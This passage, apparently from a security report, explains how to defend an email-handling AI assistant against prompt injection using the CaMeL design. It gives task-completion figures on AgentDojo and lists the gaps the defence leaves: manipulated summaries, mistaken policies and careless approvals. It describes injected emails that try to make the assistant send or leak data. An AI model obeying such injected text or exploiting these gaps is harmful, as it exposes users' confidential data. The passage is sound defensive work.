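Many security engineers would object that all this testing addresses the wrong problem. An attacker needs only one email that works, and no number of searches that find nothing can show that such an email doesn't exist. An operating system keeps programs out of other people's files by checking permissions and blocking unauthorised access. On this view, the company should likewise use ordinary code to limit the assistant's actions and the movement of data, so that the limits hold even when the model follows injected instructions.

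CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this approach. It divides the work as follows:

1. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program to carry the request out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted content and extracts what the program needs, but it can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
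4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy and blocks the call or asks the user.

If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program contains steps for reading and summarising but none for sending, and the injected email can't add one. If the employee asks for a reply to an outsider, the program contains a send step, but the policy can still stop text from the confidential file going to that address.

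This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The PIGuard detector caused a much larger loss, cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's completed tasks by almost half, although the two experiments used different set-ups. CaMeL's loss could be larger in a product whose users often ask for things the agent can't plan in advance. For example, the steps needed for "Do what Maria asks in her last email" depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

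The objection holds for any action the company can forbid outright, such as sending mail while summarising. The company should add permission checks for these actions before paying for an adaptive search, so that the search concentrates on what the code can't block.

Controls on data flow leave several risks. An injected email can still make the second model write a false summary, for example by leaving out a contract deadline, without any forbidden tool call. When the employee has asked for a reply to a supplier, the policy may have to let some facts through. The controls also do not stop the model from revealing a customer's address that it memorised in training, because that text has no label showing its source. They do not stop an employee from using a jailbreak to get harmful advice either.

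The policy can be wrong too. A developer might mark a shared folder as public by mistake, or forget that a calendar invitation can carry text to an outsider. If the system asks employees to approve every doubtful action, those who see 50 requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Tests of the interpreter will not reveal that problem, so the company also has to plant some harmful requests among the others and test how employees respond.
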